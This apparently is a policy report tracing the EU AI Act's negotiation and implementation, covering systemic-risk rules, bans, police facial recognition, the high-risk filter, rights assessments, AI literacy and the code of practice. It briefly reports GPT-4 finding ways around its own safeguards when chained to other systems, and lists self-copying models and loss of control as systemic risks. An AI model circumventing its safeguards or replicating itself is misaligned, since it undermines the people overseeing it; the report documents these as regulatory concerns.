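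Under the earlier wording, a developer could have argued that a model with few users lacked the reach to pose a systemic risk, however dangerous it was. Under the published wording, serious foreseeable harm is enough. The new wording does not make every popular model risky, since the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The change affects the arguments a developer can make when it tries to leave the upper group, and the range of risks it has to assess once inside. It does not affect which models enter the group, because Article 51 classifies them by capability. The new wording is arguably better, but Parliament made this substantive change through a procedure meant for correcting errors.

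The Council adopted the corrected text on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

### A risk defined by capability

Early legal commentators objected most to the definition at the centre of the chapter. The Act classes a model as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so the law treats a model as risky without anyone having to identify a risk. Genna calls the definition a tautology, and Kutterer uses much the same word.

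Genna concluded that criteria this vague would let the Commission conduct industrial policy by deciding which companies' models count as systemic. This seems overstated. Whether a model crosses the compute threshold is a matter of arithmetic, and below it the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. A company can also contest its classification with the Commission, a procedure Kutterer compares to the one under the Digital Markets Act. The vagueness gives the Commission room for judgment mainly in borderline cases, although there may be many of those once efficient models perform as well as larger ones.

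Kutterer's own objection is to the words "specific to". She went through the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, including false statements, bias, disinformation, help with weapons, and cyberattacks. Researchers had already found most of them in smaller models. The one new risk they observed was that GPT-4, when chained to other systems, could find ways around its own safeguards. If only risks new in the most advanced models count as systemic, most of the list falls outside the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

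The recruitment tool from the earlier sections shows the problem. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 is in the upper group, so OpenAI has to assess its systemic risks. But much smaller models also tend to rate applicants lower when they write in a language that is rare in the training data. On a strict reading of the Act, this tendency is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so Article 55 does not require OpenAI to look for it. OpenAI would have to describe any methods it used to detect bias in its data, and give the software company enough information for that company to meet its own duties. Parliament's Article 28b would have required OpenAI to look for the fault.

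A recital supports the opposite reading, since it lists discriminatory content among the systemic risks, along with major accidents, harm to democratic processes, easier development of weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so the question remains open. Kutterer thought codes of practice could settle much of it by naming the risks developers have to examine.

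The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the legislators had no list of risks and had a reason not to wait for one. In October the Presidency had written that the most capable models might have abilities that nobody yet fully understood. If so, a rule that applied only after someone had demonstrated a systemic risk would come too late, and capability would be a reasonable trigger for a duty to look for risks. On this view the definition is a presumption, and a company has the right to contest a mistaken classification. In another recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters commit to thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. This reply justifies the trigger quite well, but it is a weaker defence of the words "specific to", which limit what the developer has to look for once the duty applies.

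Kutterer, like Google in October, expected capable models to fall below the compute threshold because developers had begun training smaller models on more and better data. The Commission can respond by lowering the threshold or designating individual models.

The Commission can also raise the threshold, which creates a difficulty that early commentators mostly overlooked. The definition compares a model with "the most advanced" ones, so the standard rises whenever someone trains a better model. France wanted regular updates because it considered 10²⁵ FLOP too low. But a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't become safer when a competitor trains one with fifty times as much. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep pace, the older model's developer may no longer have to assess risks that haven't changed.

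## Bans, the high-risk filter and fundamental rights checks in the same deal

Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* counts 21 issues still open when the final trilogue began, including the rules on general-purpose models. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* describes police use of biometric surveillance, which recognises people by their faces or other bodily features, as one of the largest obstacles. The negotiators also had to decide which of Parliament's new bans to keep, and who must check a system's effects on people's rights before using it. In October they had already agreed on a filter that lets a provider declare its system not high-risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. The Presidency's notes to the ambassadors record what it was ready to offer Parliament on each subject.

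### Fewer bans, more high-risk listings

In June 2023 Parliament added bans on the untargeted scraping of faces, on emotion recognition in four settings, on predicting who will commit a crime, and on biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as race. It also restricted retrospective identification, in which police search recorded footage for a person. Bird & Bird's *Committees to vote on Compromise Amendments* relays a report that members added this restriction, which the European People's Party had opposed, after dropping a proposed ban on AI tools that monitor private communications. So some of the bargaining over the bans took place inside Parliament.

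The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023 proposed a "package" in which the Act would contain fewer of Parliament's bans, the practices left out would count as high-risk instead, and the EU might monitor how police used their exceptions. On 24 November the Presidency turned this into draft articles and told the ambassadors it knew the governments had "very limited flexibilities" on the subject.

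| Practice | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Presidency's proposal, 24 November 2023 | Published Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Ban | Ban, in Parliament's words | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere | As in November |
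| Predicting crime by individuals | Ban on assessing people or groups from profiling, personality, location or past offences | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on the system's output and infringes rights | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban for all sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban for political opinions, union membership, beliefs and sexuality, unless linked to a specific crime or threat | Ban for the same list plus race, with an exemption for categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
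| Retrospective identification | Ban, unless a judge authorises a search over a serious crime | High-risk | High-risk; police need authorisation for targeted searches |

The scraping ban was the easiest to agree on. Delegations had told the Presidency they were open to it, and Parliament's wording went through unchanged.

Negotiators halved the number of settings covered by the ban on emotion recognition. Employers may not use software to read workers' emotions from their faces, but police may be able to, and the Presidency kept a Council exception under which they need not tell people that they are using such a system. The Presidency's general argument for the exceptions was that police must be able to continue using AI in their "vital work".

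The wording on crime prediction changed most. In October the Presidency suggested a narrow addition to the ban on social scoring, to cover cases where police restrict someone's rights solely because of an AI prediction, without human supervision. The November draft kept this idea, but most predictive policing would remain high-risk, according to a comment beside it. Police could probably have avoided such a ban by having an officer look over the output before acting.

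The published Act returns to Parliament's structure but moves the word "solely", so that it bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Human review no longer exempts a prediction that has no other basis. Predictions about groups, which Parliament had included, fall outside the ban. The rewording dates from the final trilogue or the weeks after it, since the political agreement did not include a definitive legal text, as Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* pointed out at the time.

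### Live identification by police

Live remote biometric identification means comparing the faces of people in a public place with a database while they are there. The Commission proposed to ban police from using it, except to find victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects. The exception for suspects covered the 32 kinds of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

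The Council widened these exceptions by adding threats to health and critical infrastructure, dropping the condition that a threat be imminent, and including any other offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years. IAPP's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* notes that France was then planning AI surveillance of public spaces for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Parliament removed the exceptions and extended the ban to all users. Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that Parliament had gone further than the Commission by "taking away the exclusions for law enforcement".

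By November, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, Parliament was seriously considering limited live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The Presidency offered narrower exceptions than the Commission had proposed, and changed the list of offences several times:

- In October it suggested 16 offences instead of 32.
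- On 24 November it listed 13 and raised the minimum sentence to four years.
- The published Act has 16 again, with environmental crime, armed robbery and sabotage added to the November list. The four-year minimum stayed.

The negotiations also weakened some safeguards and strengthened others. In October the Presidency considered requiring a judge's decision for each use. It also considered reports to an EU body, perhaps twice a year, on how long each system ran, how many people were on the watch list, and how often the system was wrong. The November draft allowed an independent administrative authority to give permission instead of a judge, and called for an annual report on the number of decisions, without error rates. It also limited live identification to confirming the identity of a specific person the police were looking for, and required them to delete the results if the authority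 refused permission. In urgent cases the police could begin first and request permission within 48 hours. The published Act cuts this to 24 hours.

Parliament's negotiators won safeguards through bargaining but gave up the unconditional ban on live facial recognition. Amnesty International told MaltaToday, in *MEPs climb down on request for unconditional ban on live facial recognition*, that no safeguards can prevent the harm facial recognition does. If that is right, the length of the list hardly matters. The deal's exceptions are still tighter than those the Commission proposed, and much tighter than the Council's.

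### The filter in Article 6(3)

The Commission's proposal treated every system intended for a use on its list, such as recruitment or credit scoring, as high-risk. The Council's mandate exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and left the details to implementing acts. Parliament's mandate counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. The provider would have faced fines for releasing a misclassified system before the three months were up.

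In September 2023 more than 115 civil society organisations asked the legislators to restore the Commission's rule. EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), published by European Digital Rights with two partners, says that big technology companies and others in the industry had lobbied for the loophole. The groups' worry was reasonable, because a provider benefits from deciding that its own system is harmless. The case for a filter is that the list is broad, so without one, software that only finds duplicate job applications would carry the same duties as software that ranks the applicants.

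The Council of the European Union's note of 25 September proposed a compromise. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could assess its own system against three criteria, document the result and register the system. Authorities could make random checks. Parliament, usually the stricter side, still wanted looser criteria that gave providers more freedom.

Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* reports that leading MEPs kept the filter despite criticism from Parliament's legal office. When someone later requested the legal opinion, Parliament replied that no formal opinion existed. Its reply, published in AsktheEU's *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, acknowledges only an informal paper from its Legal Service, dated 13 October. The negotiators agreed on the filter eleven days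 after that date.

Under the agreed text, a system avoids high-risk classification if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The published Article 6(3) keeps this structure.

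In the recruitment example, a tool that ranks applicants profiles them, so its provider can't use the filter. A provider whose tool only removes duplicate applications to the city can probably use it. The provider decides this itself, and the deal dropped the three-month review in Parliament's mandate. An authority that disagrees first has to find the system, through the register or a complaint.

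The filter was therefore added before the trilogues, which then set its criteria. It is the only one of the four provisions traced here that mainly reduces the protection in the Commission's proposal, and both Parliament and the Council wanted some version of it.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The proposal required providers to manage risks, but a provider may not know where or on whom a customer will use its system. Parliament's Article 29a required the customer, which the Act calls the deployer, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applied to public and private deployers of nearly all the listed high-risk systems. They had to plan how to reduce the harms they found, and if they could not, they had to refrain from using the system. All deployers except small and medium-sized companies had to consult affected groups and bodies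 such as equality authorities, and allow six weeks for replies. Public authorities had to publish a summary of the assessment.

The Council had no such duty. The Council of the European Union's note of 24 November told the ambassadors that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement, and proposed a light version:

- Only public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest would have to carry it out.
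- They would rely on the provider's information for much of it, and on any data protection assessment that they had already done.
- A notice to the supervisory authority, on a standard form, would replace the consultation.
- The duty to refrain from use would disappear.

Article 27 of the published Act follows this version closely, with one extension to any company that uses high-risk AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

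The city that buys the recruitment tool must therefore carry out an assessment, but a private employer that buys the same tool need not. Parliament's text would have required both to do so. The Presidency wanted a light duty because providers and data protection law already cover some of the same issues. This argument is partly convincing, but it is weakest on how a tool affects people in a particular place, which deployers' own duty was meant to address.

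Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) objects that Article 27 has no explicit duty to prevent the risks it asks deployers to describe, that the legislators removed the consultation late, and that police and migration authorities have exceptions from publication. The criticism about prevention fits the text, because a deployer has to list the measures it will take if a risk materialises but can go ahead even if those measures are poor. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) is more favourable. It treats the assessment as something Parliament won from a proposal that mentioned fundamental rights but did not build them adequately into its risk model, and notes that rights now also play a part in several of the Act's other assessments.

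Parliament also wanted a new assessment whenever the old one no longer held during use, but the Act weakened this to a duty on the deployer to update the information. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) considers the assessment a useful model despite its narrow scope, and argues that organisations should update it after any material change in the model, the provider or the context, and should track errors and complaints during use. An outdated assessment is a particular risk for systems built on general-purpose models, because a supplier can replace the underlying model.

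### Which trades the record shows

The notes record several trades in the package on policing and rights. Practices dropped from the bans moved to the high-risk list. In return for keeping nearly all the Council's police exceptions, the Presidency offered registration in a non-public part of the EU database. It also offered a 2030 deadline for large border and justice databases that the Commission had wanted to leave largely exempt. Parliament also wanted a judge to authorise the urgent use of systems that had not had a conformity assessment. The Presidency refused and offered to restore the Commission's control over such authorisations "in exchange".

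The high-risk list also lost entries. In October the Presidency suggested accepting the Council's deletion of two uses the Commission had proposed to list: analysing large crime datasets and checking travel documents. Counting only the additions would overstate what Parliament got for its bans.

The rights assessment was part of the same bargain. The Presidency called it "closely linked" to the bans and the police exceptions, and its draft made a completed assessment a condition for live identification.

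There is no comparable evidence of a trade with the rules on models. The October note put both subjects on the agenda of the same trilogue, but in separate sections with separate solutions. In November the Presidency took its requests on the bans to one meeting of the ambassadors and its requests on the models to another. The few cross-references concern drafting. According to a comment beside one criterion for extending the high-risk list, for instance, that criterion is linked to the talks on foundation models and must wait.

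A late swap is also less likely because a compromise on models was already circulating on 7 December, a day before the talks ended. But negotiators treat a trilogue deal as a whole, and members who disliked the police exceptions may have accepted them partly because the deal contained binding rules for models. Social Europe's commentary, written just after the deal, says that the details of what the negotiators traded remained unclear. A swap made orally would not appear in the notes.

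### Palmiotto's explanation

In *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2024), Francesca Palmiotto, a legal scholar who worked at the Hertie School in Berlin, examines why the protection of fundamental rights rose at some points in the legislative process and fell at others. She used process tracing, a qualitative method that follows a decision from stage to stage to find what caused each change, and compared the positions of the Commission, the Council and Parliament before and during the trilogues.

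She found that the trilogues were the pivotal stage. Compromise was the norm, and Parliament succeeded in adding safeguards overall, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. She attributes this to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority over areas they regard as central to the state. An earlier abstract, Hertie School's *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, also describes a shift from treating AI as a product towards an approach closer to data protection law.

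The bans fit her account well. Parliament's wording survived on scraping and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, where no police force lost a tool it was using, but not on emotion recognition by police or on live identification. The other two provisions fit less well. The Council's side also cut the rights assessment for ordinary private employers, which has more to do with cost than with sovereignty, and the filter lowered protection with Parliament's support. Reluctance to cede power explains where the Council refused to compromise, but a wish to spare companies work seems to explain much of the rest.

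Palmiotto published the final version in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in June 2025. By then the bans had begun to apply.

### After the bans began to apply

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later. Fines for breaking the bans have been possible since 2 August 2025. Under the guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition covers only biometric data, so software that judges employees' moods from their emails, for example, falls outside it. The 2026 amendment left these bans in place and added one on "nudification" apps.

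Hungary provided an early test of the limits on live identification in March 2025, when it changed its law to permit the practice for protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor infractions. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* argues that this does not meet the Act's criteria and criticises EU lawmakers for not intervening. Minor infractions fall far short of the Act's 16 serious offences. Hungary's best defence would be that police who photograph a march and compare the pictures later aren't identifying anyone live. The Act's definition of live identification includes short delays, which partly answers this defence, but the Act doesn't say how short they must be.

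The case also shows a weakness in enforcement that the negotiators had discussed. The October note suggested that the Commission check national laws on live identification, act on complaints and sue governments in cases of systematic abuse. The November draft reduced this to a duty to notify the Commission of the laws and report each year. The Commission can still sue under its general powers, but the Act lets each country decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. A government that wants its police to go beyond the exceptions is unlikely to punish them for doing so.

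Another gap is that police in countries that authorise live identification must complete the rights assessment described in Article 27 before using it, although that article does not yet apply. The bans and their exceptions took effect in February 2025. Article 27 was due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment has postponed it to December 2027, along with the other rules for listed high-risk systems.

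The postponement also covers the high-risk filter. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems, and the Commission missed the date. The delay matters a good deal because providers assess their own systems, and the examples are the main protection against a provider reading phrases such as "narrow procedural task" too generously.

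The AI Office has to write a questionnaire template for the rights assessment, but the Act sets no deadline for it. A template can standardise the answers, but deployers also need a method for judging how serious a risk to someone's rights is. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* calls the design of such a method the "elephant in the room" of the Act.

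## AI literacy: from a Parliament amendment to a softened duty, 2023 to 2026

Negotiators spent almost no time on the AI literacy duty in December 2023. It is one sentence long and covers nearly every organisation that makes AI systems or uses them at work, whatever the risk. Parliament and the Council rewrote it in July 2026, days before national authorities were due to start supervising it.

### Who tabled it, and why

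The article goes back to Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish social democrat who had led Parliament's 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI. In 2022 he followed the AI Act for his group in the Culture and Legal Affairs committees. *Activities of Ibán García del Blanco related to 2021/0106(COD)*, on Parltrack, an independent site that collects Parliament's records, lists a Culture committee amendment that adds an Article 4b on AI literacy. It is dated 1 April 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and other members may have signed it too.

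García del Blanco gave his reasons in a recital. He wanted citizens as well as companies to have the "critical thinking skills required to identify harmful or manipulative uses" of AI, and he thought that this would promote democratic control of the technology. Training staff was only one part of the plan. His article had four paragraphs:

1. The EU and the member states would promote AI literacy through education and retraining.
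2. Developers and deployers would ensure a sufficient level of it among their staff and others who operate AI for them.
3. The teaching would cover how AI systems work, their risks and benefits, and how severe and how likely the possible harms are.
4. A level would be sufficient if it helped people to comply with the Act and to benefit from trustworthy AI.

In the Legal Affairs committee, he and three other social democrats also asked that member states' help for small companies include AI literacy (European Parliament, 2022).

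The idea soon had support from other groups. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022), drafted by the Czech Pirate Party member Marcel Kolaja, kept the passage on critical thinking and called for AI literacy "for citizens of all ages". The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), drafted by Zenner's employer, the centre-right member Axel Voss, included the four-paragraph article but narrowed its purpose. It dropped the reference to critical thinking and treated literacy mainly as the knowledge needed for companies to comply with the Act and for the Act to be enforced.

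Parliament's June 2023 mandate (European Parliament, 2023) stayed close to the Legal Affairs version. It still had four paragraphs and mentioned democratic control.

### What the negotiators cut

The Council's general approach contained no literacy duty, so the trilogues started from Parliament's text alone. Three of its four paragraphs did not survive.

| | Parliament's Article 4b, June 2023 | Article 4 of the Act, July 2024 |
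|---|---|---|
| The EU and member states | Must promote AI literacy across sectors, through education and retraining | No duty in the article |
| Providers and deployers | Must take measures to ensure a sufficient level among staff and others who work with AI for them | The same, but "to their best extent" |
| Content of the training | Basic notions and skills, how AI systems work, their uses, risks and benefits | Not specified |
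| Meaning of "sufficient" | A level that helps providers and deployers comply with the Act | Not specified |

The final Act dropped the paragraph that bound governments but kept the one that bound companies. Some of the dropped material survives in a recital, which Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) prints beside the article. The recital still mentions democratic control. It also calls for the Commission and the member states to help with voluntary codes of conduct on literacy, which is much weaker than a duty to promote literacy.

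Parliament's definition of "sufficient" was nearly circular, since it measured literacy by whether people could comply with a law that required literacy. Dropping it was no great loss in itself, but the definition gave companies a reference point that the final article lacks. For example, a company could have based a syllabus on what a recruiter needs to know to oversee a ranking tool.

### Confirmed without a dispute

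The Spanish Presidency's note of 24 November 2023 listed twelve topics for political decision at the last trilogue, from foundation models to fines, but AI literacy was not among them. In the note, the Presidency asked the ambassadors to confirm the agreed lines in Articles 1 to 55a but left out "EP's Article 4b", without giving a reason. Four days later, the Council of the European Union recorded that the Presidency had put Article 4b into a second package, in which the ambassadors were to confirm its green lines together with about thirty other articles and nine annexes.

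At their meeting on 1 December, the ambassadors therefore dealt with the literacy duty as one of many lines that technical staff had already agreed. They also had to settle the Council's position on general-purpose models, and none of the Presidency's questions to them concerned literacy.

The AI literacy article had received some scrutiny. The idea had been public for twenty months, three committees had handled it, and the technical meetings gave staff time to cut it down. It was an early insertion by the standards of the Act. But it had no opponent with a reason to ask hard questions. Governments fought over police powers because they stood to lose them, and Google wrote to the member states about compute thresholds. A duty on organisations to train their staff threatened nobody in particular, and few people want to argue against education.

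At least three questions went unanswered as a result. Nobody had formally estimated what the duty would cost the companies it covered, and the text did not say who would judge whether a level of AI literacy was sufficient. It was also unclear why the duty applied from 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force and eighteen months before most of it applied. The date looks like an accident of numbering. The bans started then and needed the definitions in the first chapter, so that chapter had to start at the same time, and the literacy duty is in it, as Article 4. The negotiators may have intended this, but I know of no document in which they explain it.

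### The duty, clause by clause

The 2024 article required providers and deployers "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among certain people. Nearly every phrase in the article needs some interpretation.

The AI literacy duty applies to "providers and deployers of AI systems." A deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements is a deployer. The duty has no exemption for small companies or harmless systems.

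For a general duty, Article 4 still has some odd gaps. According to the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules. Read literally, this exemption means a company has a literacy duty for a commercial spam filter but none for an open-source one. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in aircraft, trains and cars, and Article 4 is not one of them. Those sectors have their own training rules, so this gap may not matter much in practice.

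The phrase "to their best extent", which was not in Parliament's text, makes the duty one of effort. An employer that tries hard has probably complied even if one employee learns nothing. But the verb "ensure" normally refers to a result, so a cautious lawyer would have advised a company to document both what it did and what its staff learned.

The Act calls for "a sufficient level of AI literacy". It defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It doesn't define "sufficient", but it lists what to take into account: people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the persons on whom the system will be used. The level therefore rises with the stakes, so someone who uses AI to rank job applicants needs more literacy than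 someone who uses it to draft advertisements.

The "other persons" in the phrase "their staff and other persons" are those who operate or use the system on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors and agency workers. People affected by the system are not included, although the definition of AI literacy covers "affected persons". Once the negotiators had cut Parliament's first paragraph, nobody had a duty to teach them about AI.

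In the recruitment example, the software company has to train the people who build and maintain the tool, and the city has to train the officials who use it and any agency that screens applications for the city. The training should cover, for instance, the model's possible language bias. Article 4 provides nothing for the rejected applicant. OpenAI has a literacy duty for its own AI systems, such as ChatGPT, but not for supplying a model alone, because the article concerns AI systems.

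### Fines and enforcement

The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of listed provisions: up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the bans, and up to €15 million or 3% for a list that includes the main duties for high-risk systems and transparency. Article 4 is on neither list. However, Article 99 also requires member states to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act in general, which can be warnings or other non-monetary measures, so some people are not quite right to describe the duty as having no sanction. Whether a company can be fined for failing to train its staff, and how much, therefore depends on national law and may differ between countries.

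The duty is enforced by national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules. The Act's provisions on their work applied only from August 2026, so for a year and a half companies were under a legal duty that no authority was yet supervising. A breach could still have had consequences indirectly, because a court hearing a claim about a faulty AI decision might treat missing training as a sign of negligence.

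### What happened in practice, 2025 and 2026

Around the time the duty began to apply, the Commission opened an online collection of literacy practices, which it called a living repository. The entries came from organisations in the AI Pact, a voluntary network of companies preparing for the Act, and described training that was in place, partly rolled out or planned. The Commission warned that copying a practice would not create a presumption of compliance. The collection is a useful source of ideas but weak evidence of what the average employer does, because the entries are self-reported and companies that join such a network and volunteer an entry are likely to be ahead of the rest.

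More detailed help came in May 2025, when the Commission published questions and answers on Article 4. As a minimum, it expected organisations to:

- give staff a general understanding of AI and of the systems the organisation uses;
- consider whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer;
- consider the risks of the particular systems;
- build the training on that analysis, with regard to what staff already know.

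The answers were lenient on several points. Companies needed no certificate, AI officer or test of employees' knowledge, and an internal record of training was enough. Other answers were stricter than the wording might suggest. Merely asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough, and a company whose employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts had to tell them about risks such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently.

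The answers were sensible and filled much of the gap the negotiators had left. But they were not binding, came three months after the duty took effect, and could not settle what "sufficient" meant.

How many organisations complied is largely unknown. Most of the figures in circulation come from firms that sell training or legal advice, and their respondents don't represent EU employers as a whole. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has good data on AI adoption, which rose from about 13.5% of companies with ten or more employees in 2024 to about 20% in 2025. This gives some idea of how fast the group under the duty was growing, but it doesn't show what training those companies provided. It also leaves out the smallest firms and employees who use chatbots without telling their managers.

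### The Commission's proposal to drop the duty

In November 2025, nine months after the duty began to apply, the Commission proposed to remove it from companies as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission and the member states would instead encourage providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy. The Cypriot Presidency kept this approach in the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February. According to its recitals, a one-size-fits-all duty doesn't suit every kind of provider and deployer and is therefore ineffective, it adds a compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies, and AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not there are obligations and sanctions.

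The point about burden is plausible, because a small firm has to work out what the law requires before it can comply, and the word "sufficient" made that harder. The bakery may well have paid a consultant more than the advice was worth. However, the recital mentions "data" on this burden without identifying any, and otherwise relies on stakeholders' experience.

The claim that the duty was ineffective is weaker. No authority had begun to supervise it, so if it had failed, missing enforcement and late guidance might have been more to blame than the idea. The last reason could support the opposite conclusion, since legislators don't usually make something optional when they consider it a strategic priority.

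The better argument in the Presidency's text was that other training duties would remain, above all Article 26(2), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where a mistake could lose someone a job or a loan, that duty is stricter than Article 4 was. On this view, Article 4 mostly added paperwork for low-risk uses. But the same package postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, so under the Commission's version a city could have used the recruitment tool for well over a year without any training duty under the Act.

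In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the duty. They said a new task for the Commission and the member states should add to the companies' duty, not replace it. In the mandate it adopted in March, Parliament also wanted to keep the duty binding.

As in 2023, the disagreement over AI literacy never reached the political level as a separate topic. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (17 April 2026) lists five open subjects for the next trilogue, and literacy is not one of them. Parliament and the Presidency had started from opposite positions on whether companies should have a literacy duty, but technical staff seem to have settled the question, or come close, in about three weeks.

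### The wording since July 2026

The new Article 4, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has three paragraphs.

Under the first, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI systems for them. The factors to take into account are unchanged. Under a new sentence, providers and deployers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any one person.

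The second requires the Commission and the member states to "support and facilitate" these efforts, especially for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The third requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

The duty on public bodies that the negotiators cut in 2023 has partly returned, but it now serves companies and their staff. The article still does not cover the citizens García del Blanco wanted to include.

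The recital explaining the change no longer describes the duty as ineffective, and it objects to "stringent obligations" where the February text objected to a one-size-fits-all solution. But it keeps the sentence about literacy being a priority regardless of obligations and sanctions, which the Commission wrote to justify removing the obligation. The recital is therefore ambiguous about how seriously to take Article 4.

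The practical differences are easiest to see with the city and its recruitment tool. The table omits the separate duties for high-risk systems, and its less certain cells rest on an interpretation of the text that no court has tested.

| What the city does | Article 4 of 2024 | Commission's proposal of 2025 | Article 4 since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | Breach | No breach | Breach |
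| A general video about AI | Probably a breach | No breach | Arguably a breach, because measures must fit the tool and the applicants |
| A suitable course, after which one official still misreads the rankings | Probably no breach, if the city did its best | No breach | No breach |

The 2024 and 2026 wordings are fairly close, because "to their best extent" in the 2024 text already ruled out an absolute guarantee. AI Campus (2026), in *EU AI Act: AI Omnibus recalibrates Article 4*, calls the result pragmatic and welcomes that the duty remains. AI Campus is a learning platform and has an interest in employers needing courses, but its description is fair because employers no longer have to worry that one inattentive employee puts them in breach, and an authority can still act against those who do nothing.

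The new text no longer sets a standard for what staff must know. Under the old text, an authority could ask whether the city's officials knew enough for the job, even if nobody had defined "enough". Now it can ask only whether the city took measures that supported their learning and suited the context. A short course that covers the right subjects badly would be hard to challenge. Losing the standard does not matter for the bakery, but it does for an employer that uses AI to make decisions about people, at least until December 2027, when Article 26(2) starts to require competence from those who oversee such systems.

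The Commission's examples and the Board's recommendations could partly make up for this by describing what good training looks like for different uses, but Article 4 sets no deadline for either.

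## 2024 to 2026: putting the rules on general-purpose models into practice

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, its chapter on general-purpose models set goals for developers. The negotiators had left the methods for meeting them to a code of practice, and the meaning of terms such as "model" and "provider" largely to the Commission. An AI Office that was a few months old would check compliance. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

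### The code of practice

The AI Office began the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of almost 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the work, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which civil society groups criticised as privileged access.

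Article 56 required a finished code of practice by 2 May 2025. The experts delivered it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply on 2 August. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate, so the Commission did not need its fallback power to write common rules. The delay was a mild implementation gap, because companies had been able to read drafts for eight months and could not be fined until a year after the duties began.

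The code's first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies to developers of models with systemic risk and expands the few lines of Article 55 into ten commitments.

| Subject | Article 55 of the Act | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | Systemic risks, with no list in the article | Always four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others |
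| When a risk is too high | No rule | The developer sets risk levels in advance and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Outside testers | No duty to use them | Independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
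| Security | An "adequate level" of protection | The developer states which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders |
| Records | Document evaluations and incidents | A written safety framework for the company and a report on each model, both for the AI Office |

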